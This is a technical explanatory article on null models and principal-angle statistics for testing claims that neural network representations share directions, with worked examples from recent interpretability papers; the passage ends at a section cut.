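# Null models for claims that neural networks share representational directions

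## What a claim of shared directions says and why it needs a null model

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability examine the numbers inside a neural network to learn how it computes its output. Their papers often report that two things share directions. For example, refusing a harmful request and flattering a user may use the same part of a language model's internal space, or two separately trained models may arrange the same sentences in the same way. The evidence is usually an overlap score, which is higher the more the two sets of directions coincide, along with the score expected by chance.

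How much sharing to expect by chance depends on the choice of null model, a procedure that generates data or subspaces without the claimed sharing but keeps certain other properties of the real network. Researchers who choose different null models can reach opposite conclusions from the same measurement, even if they all do the arithmetic correctly.

### Activations and directions

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for every token at every layer. An activation with d numbers can be treated as a vector in d-dimensional space. In Llama-3.1-8B, which interpretability researchers often use, d is 4,096.

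Much of this work concerns the residual stream. Each token's stream starts as an embedding, the vector that the model stores for that token, and every attention block and feed-forward block then adds its output to the running total. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write this as

h_ℓ = h₀ + the sum, over layers 1 to ℓ, of (attention output + feed-forward output),

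where h₀ is the embedding and h_ℓ the stream after layer ℓ. Nothing in this sum singles out the individual coordinates, so a concept may lie along any direction at all and not just along an axis.

A direction is a vector of length one in such a space. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a concept corresponds to a direction v, where the dot product of v with an activation measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding a multiple of v to the activation shifts the model's behaviour accordingly. Barez and colleagues consider this a useful approximation that fails in some settings, for example where a network spreads one feature over several interacting subspaces. A subspace is the set of all linear combinations of a few directions. Its dimension, k, is the number of independent directions needed to span it.

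### Four ways to find a direction

Suppose a researcher has some inputs in which a concept is present and others in which it is absent, such as true and false answers to the same questions. The difference of means, Δμ, is the average activation with the concept minus the average without it. It does not depend on how widely the activations scatter around each average.

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variance, and so on. Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026), in *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, apply it to pairs of matched prompts, where one prompt elicits a behaviour such as refusal and the other suppresses it. They subtract one activation from the other in each pair, centre the differences and keep the two leading components as the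 subspace of that behaviour. Centring subtracts the average difference, which for matched pairs is exactly Δμ, so the components describe only how the differences vary from pair to pair. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) explains that without centring, the leading component approaches Δμ whenever the separation between the classes outweighs that variation.

A trained probe is a classifier, typically a logistic regression, that is trained to tell the two classes apart from their activations. Its direction is its weight vector scaled to length one, which can differ from the direction of the difference of means. For example, if the concept raises only the first of two coordinates and the same random noise enters both, the means differ along (1, 0). The best probe subtracts the second coordinate from the first to cancel the noise, so its weights point along (1, −1), 45 degrees away. *Do Probing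 and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) gives the general form. For two Gaussian classes with the same covariance, the best separating direction is proportional to Σ_W⁻¹Δμ, where Δμ is the difference of means and Σ_W is the covariance matrix within each class.

In real networks, the angle between the difference of means and a probe's direction can be much wider than 45 degrees. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) looked in Llama-3.1-8B for a direction that predicts whether the model will follow the developer's instructions or the user's when the two conflict. At their best layers, the difference of means reached a balanced accuracy of 0.81 and a logistic probe reached 0.92. Yet the absolute cosine between the two directions averaged 0.069 across layers, so they were close to perpendicular. Probe weights are also less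 stable than the difference of means. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), each of 150 probes has five versions, trained on different subsets of the questions. The median cosine between the two least similar versions is 0.82 or 0.84, depending on the model, compared with 0.99 for the difference of means. Two concepts with the same underlying direction would therefore show an overlap below 1 if a researcher estimated both with probes.

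Directions can also come from weights. Fine-tuning a model, which means training it further on a narrower task, changes each weight matrix W by some amount ΔW. The singular value decomposition splits ΔW into pairs of directions, one on the matrix's input side and one on its output side, and ranks the pairs by strength. In *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026), the k strongest input-side directions span the "principal subspace" of the update. Many developers store the update as a product of two thin matrices, ΔW = BA, a format called LoRA (low-rank adaptation). For any invertible matrix R, (BR)(R⁻¹A) is the same update. As *Rethinking Parameter Sharing for LLM Fine-Tuning with Multiple LoRAs* (2025) points out, directly comparing the A or B matrices from two training runs can therefore mislead, while the subspaces they span do not depend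 on R.

All of these methods return directions from any data. PCA, for example, returns k components even from pure noise. This is a reason to apply the same extraction to a null model's artificial data as to the real data.

### Three claims that need different nulls

The most direct claim is that two concepts or behaviours share a subspace inside one network. Both subspaces lie in the same coordinates, so one can measure the angles between them. Sharma and colleagues did this for five categories of refusal, including copyright and sexual content. Their score is the mean squared cosine of the principal angles (the successive smallest angles between two subspaces). It runs from 0 for orthogonal subspaces to 1 for identical ones. *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces* (2026) similarly compares the 20 leading directions for each of several concepts. In Llama 3.1 8B, sentiment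 and expressions of depression overlap by 0.318, and each overlaps with political stance by about 0.1.

A null model for this kind of claim must supply pairs of subspaces that lie in the same space and share no concept. How much these subspaces overlap also depends on what else they share. Sharma and colleagues found that their refusal categories all overlapped heavily at first, which they attributed to the model's decision to refuse or comply, since every category involves that decision. After they removed the directions that track it, the overlaps ranged from low to high.

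A direction from one network has no meaning in another, so the angle between them can't be measured. As Sadeghi and Becker note, the two spaces differ in dimension and basis. Researchers instead feed the same n inputs to both networks and record two tables of activations, with one row per input. The claim is that relations among the rows agree, for example that inputs which lie close together in one network also do so in the other. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, call a similarity score of this kind "uninterpretable without a baseline". Many such scores stay above zero even for independent data, and they rise as the networks get wider relative to the number of inputs. For their null model, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the rows of one table, which removes the correspondence between inputs but preserves each network's geometry exactly.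 Random subspaces can't serve as the null model here because the networks share no space to draw them from.

A claim of shared directions can also concern the weights of many models. Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis*, analysed more than 1,200 models and concluded that models of the same architecture have weights in a common low-dimensional subspace at each layer. They compared models only within an architecture, because no method exists for comparing weight subspaces across architectures. For each group, they stacked the weights, subtracted the mean and measured how many components were needed to account for most of the variance. Their reference for chance is a set of independent subspaces, as if each model had learned its own directions. This choice is debatable because the collection includes 500 LoRA adapters for a single network, Mistral-7B,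 and their common starting point could align them even if training had no universal tendency to do so. A null model that kept the common starting point would test the narrower and more interesting claim that the weights share more structure than that starting point explains.

### Covariance and anisotropy

Null models for activations differ mainly in how they treat spread, for which the standard description is the covariance matrix, Σ. For d-dimensional activations h with mean μ, Σ is the average of (h − μ)(h − μ)ᵀ. Its diagonal entries are the variances of the individual coordinates, and the entry in row i and column j measures how coordinates i and j vary together. The variance along any unit vector v is vᵀΣv. Σ has d perpendicular eigenvectors along which the data are uncorrelated, and the variance along each one is its eigenvalue, λ. PCA on the activations finds these eigenvectors and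 orders them by eigenvalue.

Activations are isotropic if all the eigenvalues are equal, and anisotropic if much of the variance lies in a few directions. The participation ratio condenses this into an effective number of dimensions:

PR = (λ₁ + … + λ_d)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_d²).

If a three-dimensional space has eigenvalues 8, 1 and 1, the square of their sum is 10² = 100 and the sum of their squares is 64 + 1 + 1 = 66. The participation ratio is 100/66, or about 1.5, although the data extend in all three dimensions. Three equal eigenvalues would give 3, and a single nonzero eigenvalue would give 1. Two sets of activations with the same ratio may have quite different eigenvalues and eigenvectors.

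Language models can be extremely anisotropic. *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (2026) reports participation ratios at the final layer of 1.4 for GPT-2 small and 1.17 for GPT-2 medium, in spaces of 768 and 1,024 dimensions. But variance is a poor guide to importance. Keeping only the 32 leading principal directions raised GPT-2's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 29.3 to 269. So two subspaces may overlap in high-variance directions that matter little to what the network does.

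Anisotropy also changes the cosines that chance produces. If all directions in 4,096 dimensions were equally likely, the cosine between two random vectors would have a standard deviation of 1/√4096, or about 0.016. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) measured cosines between the vectors that adjacent layers of a Llama model add to the residual stream, using mismatched tokens, and found a standard deviation of 0.033, about twice as large. Each layer's contributions cluster in about 500 to 800 of the 4,096 dimensions.

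### Null hypotheses, p-values and effect sizes

A null hypothesis is the statement that the claimed sharing is absent. The null model makes it computable: a researcher runs the model many times and calculates the overlap each time, and the resulting values form the null distribution. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of an overlap at least as large as the observed one. With B runs, the usual estimate is

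p = (1 + the number of null overlaps at or above the observed one) / (B + 1).

Gröger and colleagues use this formula, and so does *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), which proposes testing interpretability findings against randomised networks. Because of the added 1, p cannot fall below 1/(B + 1), which is 0.048 for 20 runs and 0.0099 for 100. A p-value is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true, and it can be very small even when the networks share very little.

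The effect size is how much the observed overlap exceeds the overlap under the null model. Researchers state it as a difference, as a ratio or in standard deviations of the null distribution, and the choice can make the same result look large or small. Suppose the observed overlap is 0.05 and the null distribution has a mean of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.002. The observed overlap is then five times the null mean and 20 standard deviations above it, even though the subspaces are nearly orthogonal. When comparing conditions, Quigley (2026), in *Matched-Null Testing of Word Embedding Geometry*, reports the difference and the ratio as well as the number of standard deviations. The standard deviation in that paper comes from only ten draws in most cases, and it depends on the null model used.

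### What a null keeps and what it destroys

Rejecting a null hypothesis shows that the data differ from the null model, and the difference may be in any property that the model does not reproduce. A useful description of a null model therefore lists which properties of the real data it keeps and which it destroys, as Quigley does for word embeddings.

| Null model | Keeps | Destroys |
|---|---|---|
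| Uniform: subspaces with every orientation equally likely | The dimensions k and d | Anisotropy and all other structure in the activations |
| Covariance-matched: random vectors with the activations' covariance | The variance along every direction | Clusters, other structure beyond the covariance, and any tie to a concept |
| Coordinate shuffle: a separate permutation of each coordinate across inputs | The distribution of values in each coordinate | Correlations between coordinates |
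| Pairing shuffle: a permutation of one network's inputs against the other's | The geometry of each network | The correspondence between inputs |

An overlap above the uniform null is weak evidence for a shared concept, because anisotropy alone can produce it. An overlap that does not exceed the covariance-matched null could be explained by the covariance, although a test with low power may miss a real excess. The two concepts may still be related.

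*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) compares one of its measurements with two nulls. The study represents the persona a language model adopts by a four-dimensional subspace of a 5,120-dimensional space, with a separate subspace for each of four domains: medicine, code, finance and sports. Between domains, these subspaces overlap by 0.513 on average, about 657 times the 0.00078 expected under the uniform null, which assumes random orientations. The other null pools the persona subspaces with those for a different contrast, such as style or topic, and shuffles the labels. This keeps the actual subspaces, including any effects of anisotropy, and removes only the distinction between persona and the other contrast. On this test, persona overlaps across domains more than topic does (0.455, p = 0.0017) but not more than style does (0.801, p = 0.9885).

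## Measuring overlap with principal angles, and what uniformly random subspaces give

The persona overlap of 0.513 and its chance value of 0.00078 are both averages over principal angles, which Camille Jordan introduced in 1875 to describe how two subspaces lie relative to each other. Most papers report a single summary of these angles, and the choice of summary affects both the apparent overlap and the value expected by chance.

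### From two sets of directions to an overlap score

Two k-dimensional subspaces have k principal angles between them, just as two lines through the origin have one. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) defines them one at a time. The first is the smallest angle between any vector in one subspace and any vector in the other. The next is the smallest angle between vectors perpendicular to the pair already chosen, and so on until the smaller subspace has no directions left.

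In practice, a singular value decomposition returns all the angles at once. For subspaces of dimensions k and l, where k is the smaller, the procedure is:

1. Orthonormalise each set of directions, for example with a QR decomposition. This gives a matrix A with k columns and a matrix B with l columns. Within each matrix, the columns have length one and are perpendicular to each other.
2. Compute AᵀB, a k × l matrix of the cosines between the columns of A and the columns of B.
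3. Find its singular values, σ₁ ≥ … ≥ σ_k. Each one is the cosine of a principal angle, so θᵢ = arccos σᵢ.
4. Average their squares. The overlap score is (σ₁² + … + σ_k²)/k.

The squared singular values of AᵀB have the same sum as its squared entries, so a researcher who needs only the score can skip step 3.

For example, suppose one plane in three-dimensional space contains the x and y axes, and another contains the x axis and the diagonal halfway between the y and z axes. They have orthonormal bases (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0), (0, 0.707, 0.707). The singular values of AᵀB are 1 and 0.707, so the principal angles are 0 and 45 degrees, and the score is (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75.

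Step 1 matters because the directions researchers extract are rarely perpendicular. The vectors (1, 0, 0) and (0.707, 0.707, 0) also span the xy plane, but are 45 degrees apart. Without orthonormalisation, they would give a score of 0.875 instead of 0.75, because both vectors have a component along the shared x axis and the calculation partly counts that axis twice. With several nearly parallel vectors on each side, the score can exceed 1.

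The principal angles depend only on the two subspaces, not on the basis chosen for each or on how strongly the network's activations vary along each direction.

### What each summary hides

According to *Grassmann angles between real or complex subspaces* (2019), no single number fully describes the separation of two subspaces in high dimensions. The table compares two pairs of three-dimensional subspaces that have the same mean angle.

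| Summary | One shared direction (0°, 90°, 90°) | A uniform tilt (60°, 60°, 60°) |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest angle | 0° | 60° |
| Largest angle | 90° | 60° |
| Mean angle | 60° | 60° |
| Mean cosine | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Mean squared cosine | 0.33 | 0.25 |

The uniform tilt has the higher mean cosine, but the shared direction has the higher mean squared cosine, so researchers using different measures could disagree about which pair of concepts shares more, even with identical data.

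The smallest angle describes only the best match between the subspaces. It suits the claim that two concepts share at least one direction, but it is a minimum over all pairs of vectors from the two subspaces, so it shrinks as the subspaces' dimensions grow, even if they are unrelated. The largest angle describes only the worst match, so a single direction without a counterpart raises it to 90 degrees, however well the others match.

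A mean angle can make a moderate overlap look negligible. If every angle is 80 degrees, which is close to a right angle, each cosine is still 0.17, about eleven times the typical cosine between two random directions in 4,096 dimensions. The mean cosine gives weak alignments more weight than the mean squared cosine does. If every cosine is 0.1, the mean cosine is 0.1 and the mean squared cosine is 0.01.

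The mean squared cosine is the easiest summary to interpret. If a vector is equally likely to point anywhere in the smaller subspace, the score is the expected fraction of its squared length that lies in the larger one. But quite different kinds of overlap can give the same score. Two ten-dimensional subspaces score about 0.1 if they share one direction and are otherwise orthogonal, or if all ten angles are about 72 degrees.

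A histogram of the angles can show a small shared core that the mean angle hides. *What Does Model Growth Really Add?* (2026) studies blocks added to an existing network, using the 36 directions in which gates on the new blocks change the model's output. In one comparison between two sets of such directions, about 15 of the 36 principal angles were below 85 degrees, about five were below 80 and about one was below 60. These counts put the mean somewhere between 78 and 87 degrees, which would not reveal the shared core. For two random subspaces, all 36 angles were at least 85 degrees, and they should be far closer to 90 because the space has almost 13 million dimensions.

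When the two subspaces differ in dimension, the score also depends on the divisor. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) divides by the smaller dimension, as Sharma and colleagues do, so a score of 1 means that the smaller subspace lies entirely inside the larger. The subspaces are identical only if their dimensions are also equal. For example, a two-dimensional subspace inside a 50-dimensional one scores 1, although 48 of the larger subspace's dimensions have no counterpart in the smaller. Dividing by 50 instead would give 0.04.

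### The expected overlap of random subspaces

One can draw a subspace under the uniform null by taking the span of k vectors whose entries are independent standard Gaussians, as *Principal Angles Between Random Subspaces and Polynomials in Two Free Projections* (Aubrun, 2021) describes. This works because rotating a standard Gaussian vector doesn't change its distribution.

Two single directions have only one angle between them. *On Graphical Models and Convex Geometry* (Bar and Wells, 2021) shows that, for uniformly random directions in d dimensions, the squared sine of this angle follows a beta distribution with parameters (d − 1)/2 and 1/2. The squared cosine therefore averages 1/d, and a typical cosine is 1/√d, which is 0.5 in four dimensions and 0.016 in 4,096.

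Large cosines between random directions become rare as the dimension d grows. Bar and Wells cite a bound on the share of a sphere's surface within a given angle of a fixed direction, which implies that the cosine exceeds ε with probability at most exp(−dε²/2). In 4,096 dimensions, a cosine above 0.1 has a probability of at most about one in 800 million. But two directions with a cosine of 0.1 are still 84 degrees apart, and only 1% of the squared length of one lies along the other.

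The expected score for two subspaces follows from a symmetry argument. Fix the k-dimensional subspace and let the l-dimensional one be random. Extend the random subspace's orthonormal basis, b₁, …, b_l, to a basis of the whole space, b₁, …, b_d. For any column a of A, which has length one,

(a·b₁)² + … + (a·b_d)² = 1.

All d terms have the same expectation, because no orientation is special, so each must average 1/d. The l terms that belong to the random subspace add up to l/d. Every column of A gives the same value, so the average over the columns is also l/d:

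expected overlap score = l/d.

The expected score doesn't depend on k, the smaller dimension, because the score is an average over the smaller subspace's directions, and each direction has the same expected overlap with the larger subspace. Enlarging the larger subspace does raise the expected score. In a 4,096-dimensional space, a single direction overlaps with a random 10-dimensional subspace by 0.0024 on average, and with a random 500-dimensional subspace by 0.12.

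The two planes in the earlier example overlapped by 0.75, which is close to the 0.67 expected for uniformly random planes (l = 2, d = 3). Their angle of zero isn't evidence that they are related either, because any two planes through the origin of a three-dimensional space share a line. More generally, Aubrun notes that two random subspaces intersect in k + l − d dimensions whenever this number is positive.

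The score varies little from one random pair to the next. Its variance under the uniform null is

2l(d − k)(d − l) / (k d²(d − 1)(d + 2)).

If k = l and both are small compared with d, the standard deviation is close to √2/d. For 50-dimensional subspaces of a 500-dimensional space, the mean score is 0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.0025, so almost every random pair scores between 0.09 and 0.11.

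### How large the largest cosine gets by chance

Although the mean is so stable, the individual angles are widely spread. Aubrun derives their distribution in the limit of large dimensions, with the ratios α = k/d and β = l/d held fixed. Apart from any angles of exactly zero, the squared cosines fill the interval between two edges:

φ± = α + β − 2αβ ± 2√(αβ(1 − α)(1 − β)).

Within this interval, the density of squared cosines x is proportional to √((φ₊ − x)(x − φ₋)) / (x(1 − x)). The largest cosine converges to the square root of the upper edge, which simplifies to

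√φ₊ = √(α(1 − β)) + √(β(1 − α)).

For two uniformly random subspaces of dimensions k and l in a d-dimensional space, the largest cosine of the principal angles is roughly (√k + √l)/√d when k and l are both small compared with d. Statisticians use the same formula for the largest canonical correlation between independent datasets.

For k = l = 50 and d = 500, the ratios k/d and l/d are both 0.1. The upper edge is 0.1 + 0.1 − 0.02 + 2 × 0.09 = 0.36, so the largest cosine between two random subspaces is about 0.6 and the smallest angle is about 53 degrees. A largest cosine of 0.6 between two 50-dimensional concept subspaces is therefore not by itself evidence of a shared feature. For two single directions in the same space, a cosine of 0.6 would be more than 13 times the typical value of 0.045. The largest cosine between subspaces is much higher because it is the maximum over all pairs of vectors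 with one from each subspace.

With k = l = 10 and d = 4,096, chance overlap is much smaller. The expected score is 0.0024, and the edge formula gives a largest cosine of 0.099, an angle of 84 degrees. The formula describes the limit of large dimensions, and with only ten directions per subspace the largest cosine is typically nearer 0.09. Simulating the null distribution is therefore better than relying on the formula when k is small.

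The table gives values for some sizes found in interpretability papers. The mean cosine and the last two columns come from the large-dimension limit.

| k = l | d | Expected overlap score | Mean cosine | Largest cosine | Smallest angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 128 | 0.086 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 56° |
| 50 | 500 | 0.100 | 0.27 | 0.60 | 53° |
| 64 | 768 | 0.083 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 56° |
| 10 | 4,096 | 0.0024 | 0.042 | 0.099 | 84° |
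| 16 | 4,096 | 0.0039 | 0.053 | 0.125 | 83° |

Aubrun shows that when two uniformly random subspaces each have half as many dimensions as the whole space, their principal angles spread evenly between 0 and 90 degrees. Some directions therefore match almost perfectly by chance. This can matter when researchers keep enough principal components to explain, say, 95% of the variance, since that can be a large share of all the dimensions.

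An exact result for finite dimensions exists for the largest angle, that is, for the worst match between the subspaces. Absil, Edelman and Koev (2006), in *On the largest principal angle between random subspaces*, show that for two k-dimensional subspaces with k < (d + 1)/2 its density is

k(d − k) · C · (sin θ)^(k(d−k)−1) · ₂F₁((d − k − 1)/2, 1/2; (d + 1)/2; sin²θ · I),

where C = Γ((k + 1)/2) Γ((d − k + 1)/2) / (Γ(1/2) Γ((d + 1)/2)). Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial, and ₂F₁ is a hypergeometric function that takes a matrix as its last argument, in this case a multiple of the identity matrix I of size k − 1. For k = 1, the formula reduces to a density proportional to (sin θ)^(d−2). Absil and colleagues compared their formula with 100,000 simulated three-dimensional subspaces of a seven-dimensional space and found excellent agreement.

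This density is useful for testing the strong claim that two subspaces match in every direction. It has little bearing on partial sharing, because the largest angle can stay near 90 degrees when only some of the directions match. In the 50-dimensional example, the largest angle between random subspaces is nearly always within a degree of 90. Most interpretability claims concern the best-matching directions or the average over all directions. A few lines of code can simulate the chance values of these summaries by drawing many pairs of Gaussian matrices, orthonormalising them and computing the chosen summary for each pair.

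### Random-subspace baselines in current papers

Park, Pyun and Jo (2026), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, use this kind of simulation to argue that two subspaces are separate. Language models sometimes choose a wrong option even though a probe can read the correct one from their activations. At each layer, the researchers trained one probe to predict the correct option and another to predict the model's choice, then measured the mean principal angle between the subspaces spanned by the two probes' weights.

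Adding the same vector to the weights for every option does not change which option a probe prefers. Park and colleagues therefore subtract the average weight vector first, which leaves at most three dimensions for a question with four options. They centre their random Gaussian weights in the same way, so that the null subspaces have the same dimension. Across 100 random pairs in a space of roughly 4,000 dimensions, the mean angle was about 88.7 degrees. This matches the theoretical average cosine of about 0.022 between random three-dimensional subspaces of this space, which corresponds to an angle of about 88.7 degrees.

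In the middle layers of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, the mean angle was between 60 and 80 degrees. It rose to nearly 90 degrees in the late layers, and the researchers concluded that the models route knowledge and prediction along distinct directions there. This is a reasonable use of the uniform null, since judging a claim of separation requires knowing what near-orthogonality looks like in a space of this size.

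However, subspaces at right angles can still carry related signals. Park and colleagues also projected the activations onto each subspace and compared how the two projections arranged the same examples. On a scale from 0 to 1, the similarity was 0.4 to 0.8 at the layers they chose for intervention, compared with at most about 0.2 for random subspaces. They explain that anisotropy can keep two projections correlated even when the subspaces barely overlap.

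The angles in the middle layers would be harder to interpret as evidence of sharing. Both probes learn from the same activations, and their labels are identical whenever the model answers correctly. Llama does so on 56.7% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions. These matching labels could align the probes' weights even if the model had no common mechanism for knowing and choosing. Random weights aren't trained on labels, so they can't reproduce this effect.

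Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, use random subspaces to support a claim of sharing. They studied how Llama-3.1-8B does plain addition and answers questions about months, weekdays and hours, such as which month comes six months after August. For each task, they searched for a subspace that holds one quantity, such as the starting month. The search adjusts the subspace until swapping its contents between two prompts changes the model's answer as swapping the quantity itself would.

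The researchers averaged the cosines of the principal angles between tasks and compared the result with 1,000 pairs of random 16-dimensional subspaces. The overlap for the output (the resulting month, day, hour or sum) rose far above this baseline around layers 16 to 20. The baseline should have a mean cosine of about 0.053, according to the limit formula. It does not quite fit comparisons involving months or weekdays, whose subspaces have only eight dimensions. The expected mean cosine is about 0.038 for two eight-dimensional subspaces and 0.058 for one of eight dimensions and one of 16. These differences hardly matter for a large overlap, but they could change the conclusion in a borderline case.

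A more serious problem is that the search doesn't begin from a random orientation. To stabilise it, Feucht and colleagues started each subspace inside the span of the leading principal components that explain at least 90% of the variance. If two tasks have similar leading components, their subspaces may overlap more than random ones before any training. Swapping activations between tasks gives stronger evidence for a shared mechanism, and the random-subspace comparison adds little to it. When the researchers moved the relevant contents from a month question into an addition prompt, the model output the predicted sum in over 60% of cases, including answers that were exactly 100 too large.

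A baseline must also use the same summary statistic as the measurement. *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (2026) reports a mean cosine of 0.248 between random 11-dimensional subspaces of a 128-dimensional residual stream, with a standard deviation of 0.017 over 300 pairs. The limit formula gives 0.251. The expected mean squared cosine is l/d = 11/128, or about 0.086, so comparing a mean cosine with that value would make random subspaces appear to overlap almost three times as much as expected by chance.

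Similarity scores computed without orthonormal bases also have nonzero expected values for random weights. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) compares attention heads with a Frobenius cosine, which is the cosine between two matrices flattened into vectors. For randomly initialised heads of dimension 128 in a 768-dimensional stream, the expected value is 128/(768 + 128 + 1), or 0.143, and a simulation gave the same result. The expected overlap score for uniformly random 128-dimensional subspaces of the same stream is 128/768, or 0.167. The two values differ because random weights stretch some directions more than others, while an orthonormal basis weights every direction in the subspace equally.

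### The hypothesis that the uniform null tests

The null hypothesis is that, given one subspace, every orientation of the other in the full d-dimensional space is equally likely. Only one subspace has to be random, because the distribution of the principal angles is the same for any fixed choice of the other, even the span of the leading principal components.

This hypothesis is much stronger than the absence of a shared concept, because it rules out any shared tendency to lie in some part of the space. Two subspaces can violate it because they represent the same concept. They can also violate it because their probes had similar labels, because a search started both of them in the same region, or because the activations are anisotropic and both subspaces tend to align with the high-variance directions.

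*Flag Varieties* (2026) tests whether the subspaces of attention heads have a preferred orientation by measuring how much those of different heads in the same layer overlap. Each head in GPT-2 small has a 64-dimensional subspace of a 768-dimensional stream, so the expected overlap between uniformly random subspaces is 64/768, or 0.083. A randomly initialised GPT-2 has an average overlap of 0.083, with no layer more than two standard deviations above the expected value. In the pretrained model, every layer exceeds the expected value, with overlaps from about 0.149 in the first layer to 0.234 in the last. All layers of Llama-3.2-1B also exceed their expected value.

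The uniform null is appropriate here because it accurately describes the network before training, as the measurement on the untrained model confirms. Training therefore produced the excess overlap, as *Flag Varieties* concludes. This doesn't show that any two heads do the same job, since training may have led all of them to share one heavily used part of the residual stream.

Overlap can be far above the random value without explaining the behavior being studied. *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* examines grokking, a sudden improvement on unseen examples long after a network has fitted its training data. It measures whether the attention block writes to the same directions that the feed-forward block reads from. In runs that never grokked, the mean cosine between these subspaces was between 0.839 and 0.947, compared with 0.248 for uniformly random subspaces. The alignment was equally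 high in runs that did grok, so it can't explain the improvement.

The uniform null is also useful for checking the code. If the average score for random subspaces differs from l/d, the pipeline contains a mistake, such as a missing orthonormalisation. Sharma and colleagues drew 15 random two-dimensional subspaces per layer and found average overlaps of 0.0005 to 0.0006, close to the theoretical values.

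### Why "N times chance" grows with the dimension

Dividing a measured overlap s by its expected value gives s · d/l, so for a fixed overlap and fixed subspace dimensions, the multiple is proportional to the dimension d of the network's activation space. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, the overlap between four-dimensional persona subspaces ranges from 0.479 for medicine and code to 0.545 for finance and sports. The average of 0.513 is 657 times chance in a 5,120-dimensional space. In GPT-2 small, which has 768 dimensions, the same overlap would be 98 times chance.

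The multiple of chance also has a ceiling of d/l, which it reaches when one subspace contains the other. The ceiling is 1,280 for the persona subspaces and 12 for the attention heads in GPT-2 small, so the overlap of 0.234 in GPT-2's last layer is 2.8 times chance. The persona subspaces overlap about twice as much as the heads do, but their multiple is over 200 times as large.

Sharma and colleagues re-estimated their refusal subspaces from resampled training prompts and reported the overlap between estimates as a multiple of chance. The average overlap was 0.686 in Llama-3-8B (1,464 times chance), 0.402 in Gemma-2-9B (745 times) and 0.331 in Mistral-7B (707 times). Gemma's overlap is 21% higher than Mistral's, but its multiple is only 5% higher, mainly because Gemma's activation space is smaller (3,584 dimensions instead of 4,096). Mistral's overlap of 0.331 means that on average two-thirds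 of the squared length of a direction in one estimate lies outside the other, so a multiple of 707 does not indicate near-perfect reproducibility.

Counting standard deviations doesn't solve the problem, because the count also grows with d. For two subspaces of equal and small dimension, the standard deviation of the null distribution is about √2/d. An overlap of 0.1 between 10-dimensional subspaces is therefore about 280 standard deviations above the null mean in a 4,096-dimensional space, but about 29 in a 500-dimensional one. A paper that states the overlap along with k, l and d lets readers see how much the subspaces share and calculate either figure.

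## How a uniform null inflates apparent sharing in anisotropic activations

The activations of trained language models vary mostly along a few directions, and the directions researchers extract from them tend to lie in the subspace these span. The directions for two unrelated concepts can therefore overlap hundreds of times as much as the uniform null predicts.

### Evidence that activations are anisotropic

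Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, measured the cosines between the activations of randomly chosen words in the early language models ELMo, BERT and GPT-2. If activations pointed in every direction equally often, these cosines would average zero. In GPT-2 they averaged about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and almost 1 in the last layer. Ethayarajh subtracted this average from other similarity scores as a baseline. For example, if random pairs of words have an average cosine of 0.99, two uses of the same word with a cosine of 0.95 are less alike than the average random pair, even though 0.95 looks high.

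*All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) traced the high cosines to between one and five coordinates per model, which it called rogue dimensions. In two layers of XLNet, another early language model, one of the 768 coordinates contributed at least 99% of the average cosine. After one coordinate was removed from the final layer, the new cosines explained only about 3% of the variation in the original ones. Setting the rogue dimensions to zero did not have a similarly dominant effect on the models' predictions.

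Newer models can be just as anisotropic. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) examined 21 models with 125 million to 14 billion parameters. At the layers where different languages appeared to share the most, the average cosine between random activations ranged from 0.86 to 0.99. In the Qwen3 and SmolLM3 models, two principal components held 98% of the variance at these layers, so the participation ratio can't exceed about 2.1, even though the largest of these spaces has 5,120 dimensions.

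Anisotropy varies widely between models. Holmström and colleagues needed 1,702 components to explain 98% of the variance in XGLM-4.5B and 3,477 in OPT-6.7B. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) compares six recent models and reports that GPT-OSS-120B is about 60 times as anisotropic as the next most anisotropic. A multiple of the uniform null that is remarkable in one model may therefore be unremarkable in another.

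### Causes, and changes during post-training

Researchers have blamed anisotropy on the next-word objective, the self-attention mechanism and the Adam optimiser. Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) emphasise word frequency in *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*. They followed each token's embedding across training checkpoints and found that frequent tokens stayed closer to their average position. The correlation between log frequency and this distance was about −0.5 in the Pythia and SmolLM2 models, but −0.2 and 0.1 in two EuroBERT models, whose developers had balanced the training data across languages.

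Bernas and colleagues also argue that training amplifies directions along which activations already vary. They fitted low-dimensional subspaces to the activations during training, and found that these captured more of the gradient than control subspaces of the same dimension. The gradient determines how training changes the weights. If this is true in general, fine-tuning runs on two unrelated tasks could change a network along overlapping directions without learning anything in common.

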